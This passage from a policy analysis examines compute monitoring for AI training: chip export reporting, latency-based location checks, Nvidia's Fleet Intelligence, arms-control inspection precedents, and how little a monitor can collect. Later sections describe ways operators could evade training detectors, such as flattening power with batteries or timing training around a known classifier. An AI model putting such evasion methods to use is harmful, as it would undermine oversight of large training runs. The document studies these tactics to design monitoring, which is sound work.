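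A separate part of the rule produces regular reports. Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, because the bureau considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Recipients with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt, but only if the supplier files a report by the first business day of the following month. According to the National Law Review, the report covers the parties and their ultimate parents, the final destination and any additional users, the product's name and export classification, its TPP, the quantity and the date. These reports cover the first two kinds of data but not how the chips are used after delivery.

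Governments elsewhere may ask for more. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. A building's total power use is much cruder than the readings a classifier uses, but combined with the number of chips, it would indicate roughly how busy the chips are.

The rule's legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale notes that the bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it clear authority over remote computing, and that Congress has not passed the bill. If a court narrowed the rule, companies would still have the customer records they had already collected.

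### Finding out where a chip is

A customer check can't show whether a smuggler has moved the hardware to another country. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in both houses of Congress in May 2025, addresses that problem. As introduced, it would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require that export-controlled chips include a way to verify their location before they are shipped abroad. Exporters would have to report any chips they learned had been tampered with or moved to an unauthorised place or user. The department could also keep a register of each exported chip's location and current user. This would collect more than location verification alone, because it would identify users and create a lasting record of which chips they run and where.

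The usual proposal for verifying a chip's location is to time its reply to a server at a known place. The server sends the chip an unpredictable number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. The signature proves which chip answered. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the message has to travel both ways, so if the reply arrives after *t* milliseconds, the chip can be at most 100*t* kilometres away. A reply within four milliseconds therefore puts the chip inside a circle of radius 400 kilometres around the server. If several servers take measurements, the chip must be somewhere in the area where their circles overlap.

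An operator can add delay but can't make a signal travel faster than light does in the fibre, so a distant chip can't appear to be nearby as long as its key stays secret. But a chip at its declared location may appear farther away than it is, because cables rarely run straight and every router adds delay. A lawful operator with a poor connection could therefore fail a check that a better-connected operator would pass, and would then have to prove its location in some other way.

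The location estimate is accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That distance corresponds to only about a third of a millisecond of round-trip delay, so small network disturbances quickly make the estimate worse. This accuracy is often good enough for export rules because it can distinguish Norway from China, though delay alone might not distinguish Singapore from Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city just across the strait.

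The measurement is coarse, which also limits what it reveals. A 20-mile circle does not identify a building, and a delay measurement contains nothing about the chip's work or its users. Most operators have already told their supplier where the chips are going. Location is probably the least sensitive of the three kinds of data for a lawful operator, unless the site itself is secret.

### Nvidia Fleet Intelligence

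Some operators face a location check even without action by Congress. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Its stated aim is "to help combat the complex issue of possible smuggling and diversion" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Nvidia introduced the tool in 2025 as optional software for managing large numbers of chips. The tool is free, and Nvidia says it covers more than 100,000 chips.

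Because the requirement comes from a supplier, an operator that objects has no regulation to challenge and can only take the matter up with the company whose chips it depends on. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement, what happens to a company that refuses, or when the requirement starts. Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery, which would reveal the chips' location and anything else an inspector can see there.

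#### What the software sends, and to whom

The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on its servers. The agent gathers readings and sends them to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The readings include power draw, utilisation, memory bandwidth (how fast data moves in and out of the chip's memory) and the condition of the connections between chips. Operators can use them to find overheating machines or wasted capacity. Nvidia judges the chips' location from server telemetry and communication delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

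The identity and location results are intended for the Bureau of Industry and Security, but accounts differ slightly on who presents them. TechRadar describes Nvidia verifying the hardware during the bureau's inspections, while TecnoAndroid describes customers using the tool to show what hardware they have and where. Under TecnoAndroid's account, an operator can see what it is handing over, whereas under TechRadar's, the bureau could learn about the operator's chips from Nvidia.

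The software agent is open source, so an operator can read the code and check which measurements it sends off-site. It is read-only, so it can observe the machine but can't change its settings or workloads. Nvidia also says that it can't disable chips. These design choices address many foreign buyers' fear that an American company or government could switch off their hardware remotely.

They do much less about how the data is used after it arrives. Publishing the agent's code does not let an operator inspect Nvidia's cloud service, see how long it keeps the readings or find out which employees can look at them. A neocloud's tenants are in an even weaker position. Their work produces the readings, but they may never learn that the neocloud has installed the agent or that Nvidia receives the data. A neocloud that has to run the agent may also find it hard to follow Nvidia's advice to disable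 telemetry for sensitive work.

On Nvidia's two newest chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, the tool also supports attestation, a signed statement from the hardware that its components are genuine and its configuration is intact. According to TecnoAndroid, the tool works with the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, but doesn't support attestation on those chips. Proof of their identity presumably relies more on software that the operator controls. Attestation can strengthen a location check without collecting any information about the workload.

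#### How close this comes to a training detector

Nvidia has presented Fleet Intelligence as a tool against smuggling. It does not classify workloads, but its readings resemble the ones that classifiers use. Two of them, power and utilisation, are among Rahman and Tajdari's nine counters. A third, memory bandwidth, is closely related to their counter for how busy the memory is. Fleet Intelligence also monitors the connections between chips, which carry the traffic that Rahman and Tajdari could not measure and suggested adding. Locating a chip requires none of these readings, only a delay measurement and a signature.

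How often the agent sends data largely determines whether anyone could use it to detect training. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier uses one reading a second from each counter, or 86,400 a day. An agent that reported once a minute would send 1,440 a day, too few to show the patterns over time that distinguish training from inference. If the agent sent readings every second, Nvidia would have most of what it needed to build a classifier, and it could easily record examples of training on its own chips to train the classifier.

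Less frequent readings would still show how many chips a long run used and for how many days. Nvidia would then hold a record of an operator's largest projects while selling chips to that operator's competitors.

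## Does protecting privacy make a monitoring rule easier to adopt?

Rahman and Tajdari's claim that governments are more likely to adopt monitoring that protects law-abiding operators depends on that protection reducing opposition. Monitoring makes operators, and sometimes whole countries, disclose things they would rather keep private. They can often stop the rule, companies by lobbying or taking their business elsewhere, and countries by refusing to sign. A rule that requires less disclosure gives fewer of them a reason to resist, so it has a better chance of being adopted.

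Protecting privacy may not make a monitoring rule easier to adopt. Disclosure may be a small part of what opponents dislike, and the people whose information is disclosed may have no say in the decision. Opponents may also reject a monitor that discloses almost nothing today because they expect its owner to change it later.

### Why states refuse inspections

Political scientists have worked out the first two steps most fully for weapons. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states rarely agree to limit weapons, even though an agreement would save both sides the cost of an arms race. They argue that fear of cheating can't fully explain this, because a state can prove its honesty by letting inspectors in. But an inspector who checks a military base for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

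Their model has two states, one that might arm in secret and one that might monitor it. In each period, an attempt to arm costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*, and the monitor detects it with probability *τ*. A deal deters cheating only if

*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*

Here *S* is what the two states save in total by having a deal, which is the most the monitoring state can offer as a reward for compliance. *G* is what the other state gains from being armed rather than facing punishment, and *δ* is the weight both states give to the next period. The left side is the reward a cheating state can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. With invented values of *λ* = 0.1, *S* = 10, *G* = 60, *k* = 1 and *δ* close to 1, the monitor must detect at least 44% of attempts in each period. If *G* rises to 80, it must detect at least 67%.

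Besides that minimum, there is a maximum level of monitoring that the inspected state will accept. Closer inspection teaches the monitoring state more that would help it in a war, and beyond some point it would do better to use that knowledge than to keep the deal. The inspected state can foresee this, so it refuses monitoring beyond that point. A deal is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. Coe and Vaynman show that if monitoring had no effect on who would win a conflict, the two sides could always reach a deal, no matter how tempting cheating was.

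This is the best theoretical support for the argument that protecting privacy makes a monitoring rule easier to adopt. Operators will accept more monitoring if it keeps their unrelated secrets safe. But the monitoring side still needs the same minimum level of detection, so a design that protects secrets by detecting less may lose that side's support.

Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in several negotiations. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it expected the United States to use what inspectors learned to overthrow the regime. It did so even though it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them to keep watch on Germany. The powers did agree to limit large warships, which each could count through espionage.

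Some states have refused inspections for reasons closer to commerce. In *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, Greco (1991) describes how France and Britain rejected inspections of weapons production during the negotiations on conventional forces in Europe. They objected because inspectors would have entered their factories but not those in the United States, Canada or the Soviet Union east of the Urals. Their objection was partly about secrecy and partly about fairness, and a more discreet inspection would have addressed only the concern about secrecy.

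The INF Treaty, which eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, is an example of limited monitoring that both sides accepted. Coe and Vaynman compare two rounds of negotiation and attribute the eventual agreement to a milder trade-off between transparency and security. Greco notes that the United States refused intrusive inspection of missile factories on security grounds. The two sides settled for permanent monitoring at factory gates, which let inspectors check what came out without seeing how the factory made it.

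Coe and Vaynman expect that monitoring will need to be more intrusive when the restricted activity looks like ordinary civilian work, and that it will meet more resistance when other secrets are kept in the same place. AI chips are a hard case on both counts, because training and inference run on the same chips and a developer's most valuable secrets pass through them. Private companies own most of the data centres, which helps because inspectors would see fewer military secrets there than on a base.

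The model leaves out some things that matter for chips. Monitoring itself is free in the model, so the model can't show whether cost drives opposition. It also assumes both sides know exactly how much the monitor reveals, so no state rejects a harmless monitor because it suspects a hidden function. Finally, the model covers rival states that can each refuse monitoring, whereas a national regulator doesn't need every company's consent.

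### Two treaties with nearly the same safeguards

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors visit ordinary chemical plants, because many industrial chemicals can also be used to make weapons. The convention's "managed access" rules are meant to protect the plants' secrets. The inspectors and the host country negotiate which places they will see and how closely. The country may take whatever measures it considers necessary to protect confidential information, but it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' questions some other way.

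American chemical companies helped write the inspection rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Frederick Webber, who led the Chemical Manufacturers Association, told the Senate in April 1997 that protecting business secrets had been the industry's top priority and that the treaty achieved it. According to the hearing record, *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), he said that a company facing routine inspections could negotiate ground rules for its site in advance, and that an inspector who wrongly disclosed information would be personally liable. The association tested the rules in seven full trial inspections, according to a White House fact sheet, *Industry, business support CWC* (1997). The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) Ratification* (1997).

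The treaty also required little of most companies. William Reinsch of the Commerce Department testified that about 2,000 plant sites would have to file declarations. More than 90% of them would give only their location and a general range of production, without naming any chemicals. He expected about 40 routine inspections of American commercial sites a year.

This case supports the adoption argument better than any other, but the industry had other reasons to support the treaty. The association estimated that American companies would risk losing $500 million to $600 million a year in trade if the United States stayed out, because the treaty restricts trade with non-members. Webber also said the treaty would force other countries to do what the United States was already doing. In 2008, the International Council of Chemical Associations listed protection of business secrets as one requirement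 of good regulation, along with manageable paperwork and equal treatment of competitors. The industry probably would not have supported the treaty without secrecy rules, but the trade at stake gave companies a reason to want it.

Some companies were unconvinced. Ralph Johnson of Dixie Chemical, a specialty manufacturer with about 200 employees, pointed out that makers of bulk chemicals can buy their methods on the open market, whereas a specialty producer depends on methods nobody else knows. An inspector watching one of his reactors could learn its temperature, pressure, catalysts and ingredients. Similarly, an AI company serving a well-known public model loses little if a monitor recognises the model, while a laboratory with a new architecture might lose its lead. An industry association's approval may therefore not represent the firms with the most to lose from disclosure.

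Kathleen Bailey of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory raised a problem similar to the one with power readings. In a mock inspection of a rocket-propellant plant, a government team took samples outside the building. From these samples, analysts identified the chemicals in the propellant and learned much about how the plant made it, all of which was classified. Managed access limits where inspectors can go, but she argued that it could not protect information revealed by material that had already drifted outside. Reinsch replied that the Defense Department had procedures to limit what the inspectors' equipment would reveal.

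Even a narrow rule can frighten people outside its scope. Wayne Spears, who owned a company making plastic pipe fittings, told the senators that he had written more than 10,000 letters against the treaty because he feared surprise inspections. After he left the room, Senator Joe Biden said that the company would not be subject to any inspection.

A similar offer failed four years later. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans germ weapons but has no system for checking compliance, so in 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol to add one. Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues (2000), in *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States*, noted that the draft contained managed-access rules nearly identical to the chemical ones. The article was a joint statement by arms control advocates and members of the American drug industry's trade association, PhRMA. PhRMA,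 which had supported the chemical treaty, accepted annual declarations and investigations of suspected violations but opposed routine visits because it thought they risked companies' secrets and reputations.

In July 2001 the United States rejected the protocol. The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, said in the *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) that its safeguards for business secrets were insufficient. He explained that even ordinary facts could be sensitive in this industry, because a plant's capacity indicates the size of its market and its potential profit. Inspectors might also infer secrets from things that looked innocent. He warned that a company could draw suspicion by using the safeguards, since rivals might make accusations that it could refute only by revealing more. An AI operator that refused to hand over records after a false alarm could face the same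 problem.

Mahley also said that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not produce useful information, because thousands or tens of thousands of American facilities could be relevant and their number and locations kept changing. If he was right, better confidentiality would not have saved the protocol. He further objected that the protocol threatened American biodefence work and that some countries wanted to use it to dismantle export controls.

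Other governments disagreed with him. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, report that more than 50 of the roughly 55 negotiating states had backed the text as the basis for agreement, and they call the American reasons illogical. The change of president may also have mattered. Whitehair and Brugger, in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*, quote a former Clinton official who said the Clinton administration would have "embraced" the protocol, though Secretary of State Colin Powell thought it would probably have reached the same conclusion. Vaynman's later book gives domestic politics a larger role than her article with Coe did. According to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, she argues that uncertainty caused by changes of leadership or social unrest can make arms control possible.

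Protecting secrets can also reduce support for a proposal. Mahley quoted one delegation that wanted every reference to business secrets deleted, arguing that only a few advanced countries cared about them. Greco had warned a decade earlier that too much confidentiality could undermine trust in a treaty. His example was the International Atomic Energy Agency, which had kept companies' secrets well but faced growing calls to tell the public more about what it found.

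The two treaties had nearly the same safeguards but opposite results in Washington. Apart from the change of government, the clearest difference between them is whether inspections seemed likely to work. Mahley said that chemical weapons ingredients come from a limited number of recognisable plants, which inspectors could visit regularly, and that biology has no equivalent. Large AI data centres resemble the chemical plants because there are relatively few of them. A rule that also covered the many thousands of smaller data centres would look more like the biological protocol, and protecting operators' privacy would do less to win support for it.

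### The Clipper chip and Apple's photo scanner

Two American technology proposals also included protections and failed. In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls. The government would keep a copy of each chip's key so that police could listen with legal authority. To prevent abuse, it planned to split each copy between two agencies so that neither could decrypt a call alone.

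Critics had little reason to rely on that protection. The encryption method was classified, so independent experts could not examine it freely, and both agencies holding the keys belonged to the government that wanted to listen. Companies expected foreign customers to avoid telephones whose keys the U.S. government held. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that users could keep the encryption while defeating the government's access, so the scheme might also miss the people it was supposed to catch. Participation was voluntary, and few people bought the devices. By 1996 the administration had turned to other ways of getting access to keys.

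Clipper supports the first two steps of the adoption argument, because buyers who disliked the exposure stayed away. It is a weak test of the third, because its design did not limit how much an intruder could learn. Splitting the keys made unauthorised listening harder, but anyone who obtained both halves could hear the whole call.

Apple's plan in August 2021 is a better test because it limited both. Apple wanted to detect known images of child sexual abuse among photos that people uploaded to iCloud, its online storage service. The iPhone would compare a digital fingerprint of each photo with a list of fingerprints of known images. Cryptography would hide the results from Apple until an account had about 30 matches, and after that Apple's reviewers could see only the matching photos. Apple estimated the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year.

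More than 90 civil society organisations asked Apple to drop the plan. Many critics accepted that it would disclose little at first, but feared that a government could order Apple to add other images, such as political ones, to the list. Apple promised to refuse and said it would use only fingerprints that child-protection organisations in at least two countries had supplied. It postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. The following year, Apple argued that scanning for one kind of content could lead to bulk surveillance.

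Other companies were already scanning photos on their own servers, where they could see every picture, and had drawn much less protest. Apple's proposed method would have revealed less but met more resistance, at least partly because the scanning would take place on devices its customers owned. People seem to have judged the proposal by what the system could later be used for.

Reading a tenant's power draw on a provider's AI machine is more like scanning a server. Putting a monitor into the firmware of chips that a company or foreign government owns is closer to Apple's plan. Owners might therefore resist a very discreet monitor more strongly than tenants resist an intrusive one. The analogy is loose, because Apple faced a large public and a highly emotional subject, while a chip rule would affect a few thousand organisations with lawyers and engineers.

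### Evidence from survey experiments

Survey experiments can isolate the effect of a design, which case studies can't do because so much else differs between them. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers ran several on apps that warned people they had been near an infected person. Zhang, Kreps and colleagues (2020) showed about 2,000 American adults descriptions of imaginary apps and randomly varied six features. Only one feature, storing the data on users' phones instead of a central server, had a statistically significant effect on how likely people said they were to download the app. The result supports the idea that a more private design attracts more users.

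A smaller survey points the other way. Li, Yang and colleagues (2020) described the risks and benefits of six designs for contact-tracing apps to 208 Americans, and most preferred those that used a central server. Their preference depended on who would get the information, and they were more willing to let an authority know who they were than to let technically skilled users work out who was infected.

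That finding may apply to AI operators. A start-up that rents chips from a competitor's business partner might prefer to be monitored by a government inspector rather than the provider, while a company in another country might prefer almost any monitor to the American government. A design that protects information from one party by entrusting it to another could gain some supporters and lose others.

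The survey experiments don't show how large such effects would be for companies or governments. The participants were individuals who said what they would do with a free, voluntary app. A company considers legal risk, contracts and what its competitors must do, and a government considers its security. At most, the surveys show that design can change people's willingness to accept monitoring when everything else stays the same.

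### Reactions to location checks on chips

Chip location checks reveal very little, but they are still disputed. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, a chip sold in China, as Fortune (2025) reported. The regulator was worried that someone could track the chips or switch them off remotely. Its statement, quoted by TRT World (2025), mentioned American lawmakers' calls for location tracking on exported chips. The Chip Security Act was only a bill at the time, so a proposal was enough to provoke the reaction.

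As Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out, the proposed timing check needs neither a backdoor nor a remote off switch. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches, but this could not settle the matter. Nvidia is an American company that could update the software, and Chinese officials could reasonably wonder what a future American law might require.

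China had other motives too. It wants its companies to depend less on American chips, and doubts about Nvidia's products help domestic suppliers such as Huawei. The public statements don't show how much of the objection was fear of surveillance and how much was industrial policy. A more private location check would address only the fear of surveillance, and only if Chinese engineers could verify how it worked.

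American industry groups opposed the bill for different reasons. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, TechNet and others asked Congress to reconsider the "burdensome" tracking requirements, and they wanted a review of technical feasibility first. Cost seems a weak explanation for their opposition. Transformer cites estimates of less than $1 million for the firmware update, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each. Even if the true figure were ten times higher, it would be small for an industry that sells many billions of dollars' worth of chips.

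Lost sales are a more plausible motive. Transformer reports that Nvidia treated backdoors and tracking as the same problem, because either could make foreign customers distrust it. So the company cared about its customers' privacy, or at least about whether they believed they had it. Its critics note that it would also sell fewer chips if smuggling became harder, which gives it a reason to oppose even a location check that customers fully trusted.

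Nvidia later built its own location check, which TRT World described as an optional update. The company now plans to require foreign neoclouds to use Fleet Intelligence, even though that tool collects more data than the simple timing check Nvidia had declined to endorse as law.

This comparison fits poorly with the argument that protecting privacy makes a rule easier to adopt. Nvidia accepted the more revealing system, which it runs itself, and resisted a legal mandate that could have worked with less information. Privacy wasn't the only difference, since political pressure had grown in the meantime and American prosecutors had charged smuggling rings over chips worth more than $160 million. Nvidia also gives up little privacy itself. The neoclouds and their tenants reveal their operations, and they have much less influence over the decision. A design that protects privacy makes a rule easier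 to adopt only to the extent that those it protects can block the rule or persuade someone who can.

For cloud customers, the American debate has focused more on competition. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, warned the Commerce Department that if the United States acted alone and too strictly, customers might move to less regulated countries and global cloud companies might shift business to foreign subsidiaries. Though independent of the cloud companies, they were trying to design a rule that the industry could accept. They mostly proposed limiting the rule's scope, for example by requiring identity checks only above a high compute threshold and restricting named organisations instead of whole countries.

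One proposed privacy technique, private set intersection, lets two companies find the customers they have in common without showing each other the rest of their lists. Providers could use it to learn whether a customer close to the threshold was also renting large amounts of compute elsewhere. This would answer some objections to sharing customer records, including possible antitrust problems, though a company would still learn something about its competitor's large customers.

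### How much of the opposition is about privacy

Cost, sovereignty and distrust of the monitor's owner explain much of what happened in these cases, and privacy protection affects each differently. It does almost nothing to reduce compliance costs and may raise them, since managed access takes time to negotiate and cryptographic tools take engineers to build. It can ease worries about sovereignty when a government mainly fears espionage, but not when the government objects to any foreign authority over its industry. It reduces the damage a distrusted owner can do, provided that outsiders can confirm how the monitor works and the owner can't secretly change it.

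There is fairly strong evidence that weak privacy protection can prevent a rule from being adopted. Coe and Vaynman document states refusing inspections because of what inspectors might learn, and the chemical industry made confidentiality its first demand. There is much weaker evidence that adding protection will win adoption. The biological protocol and Apple's scanner both had serious protections and still failed, while the chemical treaty succeeded with the help of a large trade incentive and a narrow scope.

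How much privacy protection helps a rule on AI training get adopted probably depends on who has to agree to it. A national regulator could use a monitor that reveals less to reduce opposition from laboratories and cloud companies worried about their trade secrets, especially if the rule covers only large data centres. The United States and China may need a monitor that protects privacy to reach any agreement on inspections, but Beijing's reaction to the H20 chip suggests that such a monitor would be far from enough while one side makes and controls the hardware.

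A government could run a fairly simple, direct test by offering operators two versions of a proposed rule, with the same threshold, costs and penalties but different limits on what the monitor collects, and comparing their responses during consultation. Companies might exaggerate their objections to get the weaker version, so the comparison would be more informative if they also had to choose between actual contracts. Rahman and Tajdari's claim is plausible for some operators, but no one appears to have run such a test for AI chips, so the effect remains unmeasured.

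## How little can a monitor collect and still work?

To make a monitoring rule less revealing, a government would have to decide which operators to watch, what to measure and how often, where to analyse the readings, what to send to the verifier, and how long to keep the rest. Choosing the less intrusive option at each point exposes less about lawful operators but usually makes a hidden run harder to catch. For several of these choices, researchers have measured how much detection ability is lost, and the loss is often small.

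### Whom the monitor covers

Operators that are exempt from monitoring disclose nothing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty that would halt work towards AI far more capable than people. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, but not for smaller ones. Any cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a small university group or a clinic with its own server would stay outside the scheme.

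A cut-off like this works because a small cluster takes a long time to finish a large run. If each chip performs *s* operations a second, a cluster needs *R*/(*sT*) chips to finish a run of *R* operations in *T* seconds. At Shavit's figure of 10¹⁵ operations a second for an H100, that is about 3,200 chips to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, 320 to reach 10²⁵ and 32 to reach 10²⁴. Real clusters run below full speed, so they would need more chips. The treaty's 16 chips would take about two years to reach the ban's threshold but only a week to reach 10²², so the draft misses some small runs that should have approval.

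Splitting a run among exempt clusters or several providers would widen that gap. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) explains that most risks vary continuously while a threshold draws a sharp line, so regulators have to compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what they can measure. The compromise is easier when a rule covers only the largest runs. A rule at 10²⁶ FLOP could exempt nearly every operator and lose little, whereas the treaty's limit is below the compute used for DeepSeek-R1, an openly available model, and would cover many more operators.

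Narrowing the scope of monitoring does not protect the privacy of the operators it still covers. Under the draft treaty, inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information.

### Where the sensor sits

Profilers collect far more than a rule on training requires and slow the chip too much to run all day. The nine NVML counters slow it less and give less detail. A current probe on the power cable measures only one signal, but at the sampling rate Gargiulo and Kulp used, it takes 864 billion samples a day from each chip.

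That extra detail helps against disguises. In the hardest one they tried, the operator trained only a small set of added weights and hid each update in a long stretch of inference. A classifier trained on other disguises, but not this one, caught between 48% and 88% of these recordings. Adding a separate check for the dip that an optimiser update leaves in the current raised detection to at least 98%. Rahman and Tajdari caught a similar disguise 43% of the time with the counters, but the two studies used different models and chips, so the results are only roughly comparable. The probe also requires someone to reach every machine and probably keep watching the site. It makes most sense where the operator owns the machines and could falsify the counters. A cloud company gains less from it because it already controls the machines its tenants use.

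At the other extreme, a single meter can measure the power use of a whole building. Kimpson and colleagues simulated such a meter and found that two readings a second were enough. That makes 172,800 readings a day. Nine counters on each of 10,000 chips, read once a second, would produce 7.8 billion, or 45,000 times as many.

The method relies on the rhythm of large training runs. About once a second, the chips calculate together, pause to exchange results and start again, so the building's power use rises and falls in a regular beat. The software splits a five-minute power recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and measures how strong each frequency is in each frame. It then searches for the strongest path from frame to frame, with a penalty for jumping between frequencies. Training produces a steady line that drifts slowly in frequency, whereas inference spreads its power across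 many frequencies. The software flags a recording if its path scores higher than 99% of simulated recordings without a large training run.

With a meter that took at least two readings a second, this method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs at a 1% false-alarm rate. It tolerates a drifting beat, unlike a simpler test that looked for one fixed frequency, which caught 98% of runs when the beat was steady but only 23% when it drifted by 0.4 cycles a second. All of these figures come from simulated power data. The training part of the simulation follows published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues devised the inference part themselves and have not compared it with a real facility. The 96% is therefore a forecast, and lawful work in a real building could be noisier than in their model.

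#### Why a pooled signal says less about each tenant

Suppose 100 tenants share a building and each draws the same power on average. If their loads rise and fall independently, the swings partly cancel, and the building's total load varies only about ten times as much as one tenant's, instead of a hundred times as much. Someone trying to follow one tenant has to find its changes among swings about ten times as large.

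Chips in the same training run speed up and slow down together, so their power swings add up instead of cancelling out. Ten thousand synchronised chips produce a swing 10,000 times as large as one chip's, while 10,000 unrelated chips produce one only about 100 times as large. Pooling therefore hides small, separate jobs but still reveals a large synchronised run, which suits a rule aimed only at large runs. When Kimpson and colleagues reduced the training run's share of the AI load to a fifth, the method still detected every run.

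This protection depends on several companies sharing the building. If one company fills it, the meter records that company's load, including its busy and quiet hours. In a shared building, an alarm doesn't identify the tenant responsible, so the provider may have to examine several lawful customers to find the run that triggered it. Billing records would shorten the list by ruling out tenants with too few chips for such a run.

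An operator could also install batteries that charge during each pause and discharge during each calculation, so that the meter records a flat load. The verifier could then place a meter between the batteries and the chips, but its readings would cover a smaller group of machines and reveal more about them. Without batteries, varying the amount of work in each training step was the best disguise in the simulations. It hid 73% of five-minute recordings, but in a test with a small language model, the operator needed 93% more compute to train the model equally well.

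### How often it measures

Taking readings less often reveals less about an operator's activity, but it can also remove the evidence a monitor needs. In the building simulations, detection stayed high at two readings a second but fell to 33% at one.

Averaging has the same effect, because a meter that reports the mean power over *τ* seconds multiplies the amplitude of a beat of *f* cycles a second by |sin(π*fτ*)/(π*fτ*)|. With one cycle a second and a one-second average, this factor is zero, because each average covers exactly one rise and one fall. Kimpson and colleagues found that detection was 94% with half-second averages and 32% with one-second averages. Readings from a building's billing meter, which typically reports every few minutes at best, would contain no trace of the beat. Two readings a second are enough only if the meter doesn't filter out fast changes before sampling. With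 a sharp filter, it would need about 3.4 readings a second.

One reading a second from the chip counters is enough because the classifier combines nine signals and doesn't need to follow each cycle. It may not need a continuous recording either. Rahman and Tajdari got almost the same accuracy with 45 readings from a five-second window as with 270.

A monitor could collect less data by taking a few short samples at random. If it recorded one five-second window at an unpredictable moment in every ten minutes, it would take 144 windows, or 6,480 readings, a day from each chip, which is 120 times fewer than continuous recording. A chip that spent only 5% of the day training would still have a 99.9% chance of being sampled at least once while training, since 1 − 0.95¹⁴⁴ is about 0.999. But if the published false-flag rate of 3.06% also held for these short windows, a lawful chip would collect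 about four false flags a day, so the monitor would have to ignore chips with only a few. It would then miss operators who train a little at a time, but still catch those who train for most of the day, as a large run must. Random samples would also miss the start of most jobs, when the filling of a chip's memory gives the classifier useful evidence. Rahman and Tajdari did not test this design, so its accuracy is unknown.

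Lowering a current probe's sampling rate also seems to reduce accuracy very little. Gargiulo and Kulp found that accuracy fell to 92.1% at 76,000 samples a second but rose again to 94.6% at half that rate, so differences of two or three points are probably noise.

### Where the classifier runs

If the classifier runs where the chips are, only its verdicts have to leave the site, whereas running it on the verifier's own computers means sending out every reading. For an operator, this choice may matter more than the number of counters, because it determines who holds the data that someone could use to recognise a model.

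An operator may get to study the classifier, which would make detection less reliable. In their final round of tests, Rahman and Tajdari gave the evader access to the classifier's inner workings. One trick placed four seconds of training across the boundary between two five-second windows, so that training filled less than half of each. Another ran a copy of the classifier alongside the work and trained only while the estimated probability of training stayed below 0.30. These tactics evaded the existing classifier up to 94% of the time. After the researchers added examples of them to its training data, the classifier caught them all, but its detection rate was only 43% to 87% for such tactics when the particular one was not in that data.

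They call this a disaster scenario, comparable to a developer stealing the classifier from the regulator. Theft is easier when the classifier runs on the operator's premises. The danger is smaller in a cloud, where the provider can run the software in a layer its tenants can't access. The provider already holds the readings, so tenants would reveal nothing more to it, and the regulator would receive only the verdicts. An operator with its own data centre would need a sealed device that neither it nor the regulator could alter alone.

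### What leaves the site

A monitor can discard most of the data it collects before it reports anything. Reading nine counters on one chip once a second produces 9 × 86,400 = 777,600 readings a day. The classifier labels a 30-second window every 15 seconds, which gives about 5,760 labels a day. A monitor that combined those labels would report one result a day for the chip.

The device needs to keep only the latest 30 readings from each counter, 270 numbers in all, and it overwrites the oldest as new ones arrive. It adds one to a tally for each window of readings that looks like training. At midnight it compares the tally with a fixed limit, such as half the day's windows, sends "yes" or "no", and resets the tally to zero.

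A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, and only when both answers are equally likely. If the chance of "yes" is *p*, the average information is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). For a lawful site that gets "yes" on one day in a thousand, each daily answer carries about 0.011 bits on average, or roughly four bits over a year. The window verdicts could carry up to 5,760 bits a day, although neighbouring windows usually agree, and the raw readings, stored as 16-bit numbers, would fill 12.4 million bits a day.

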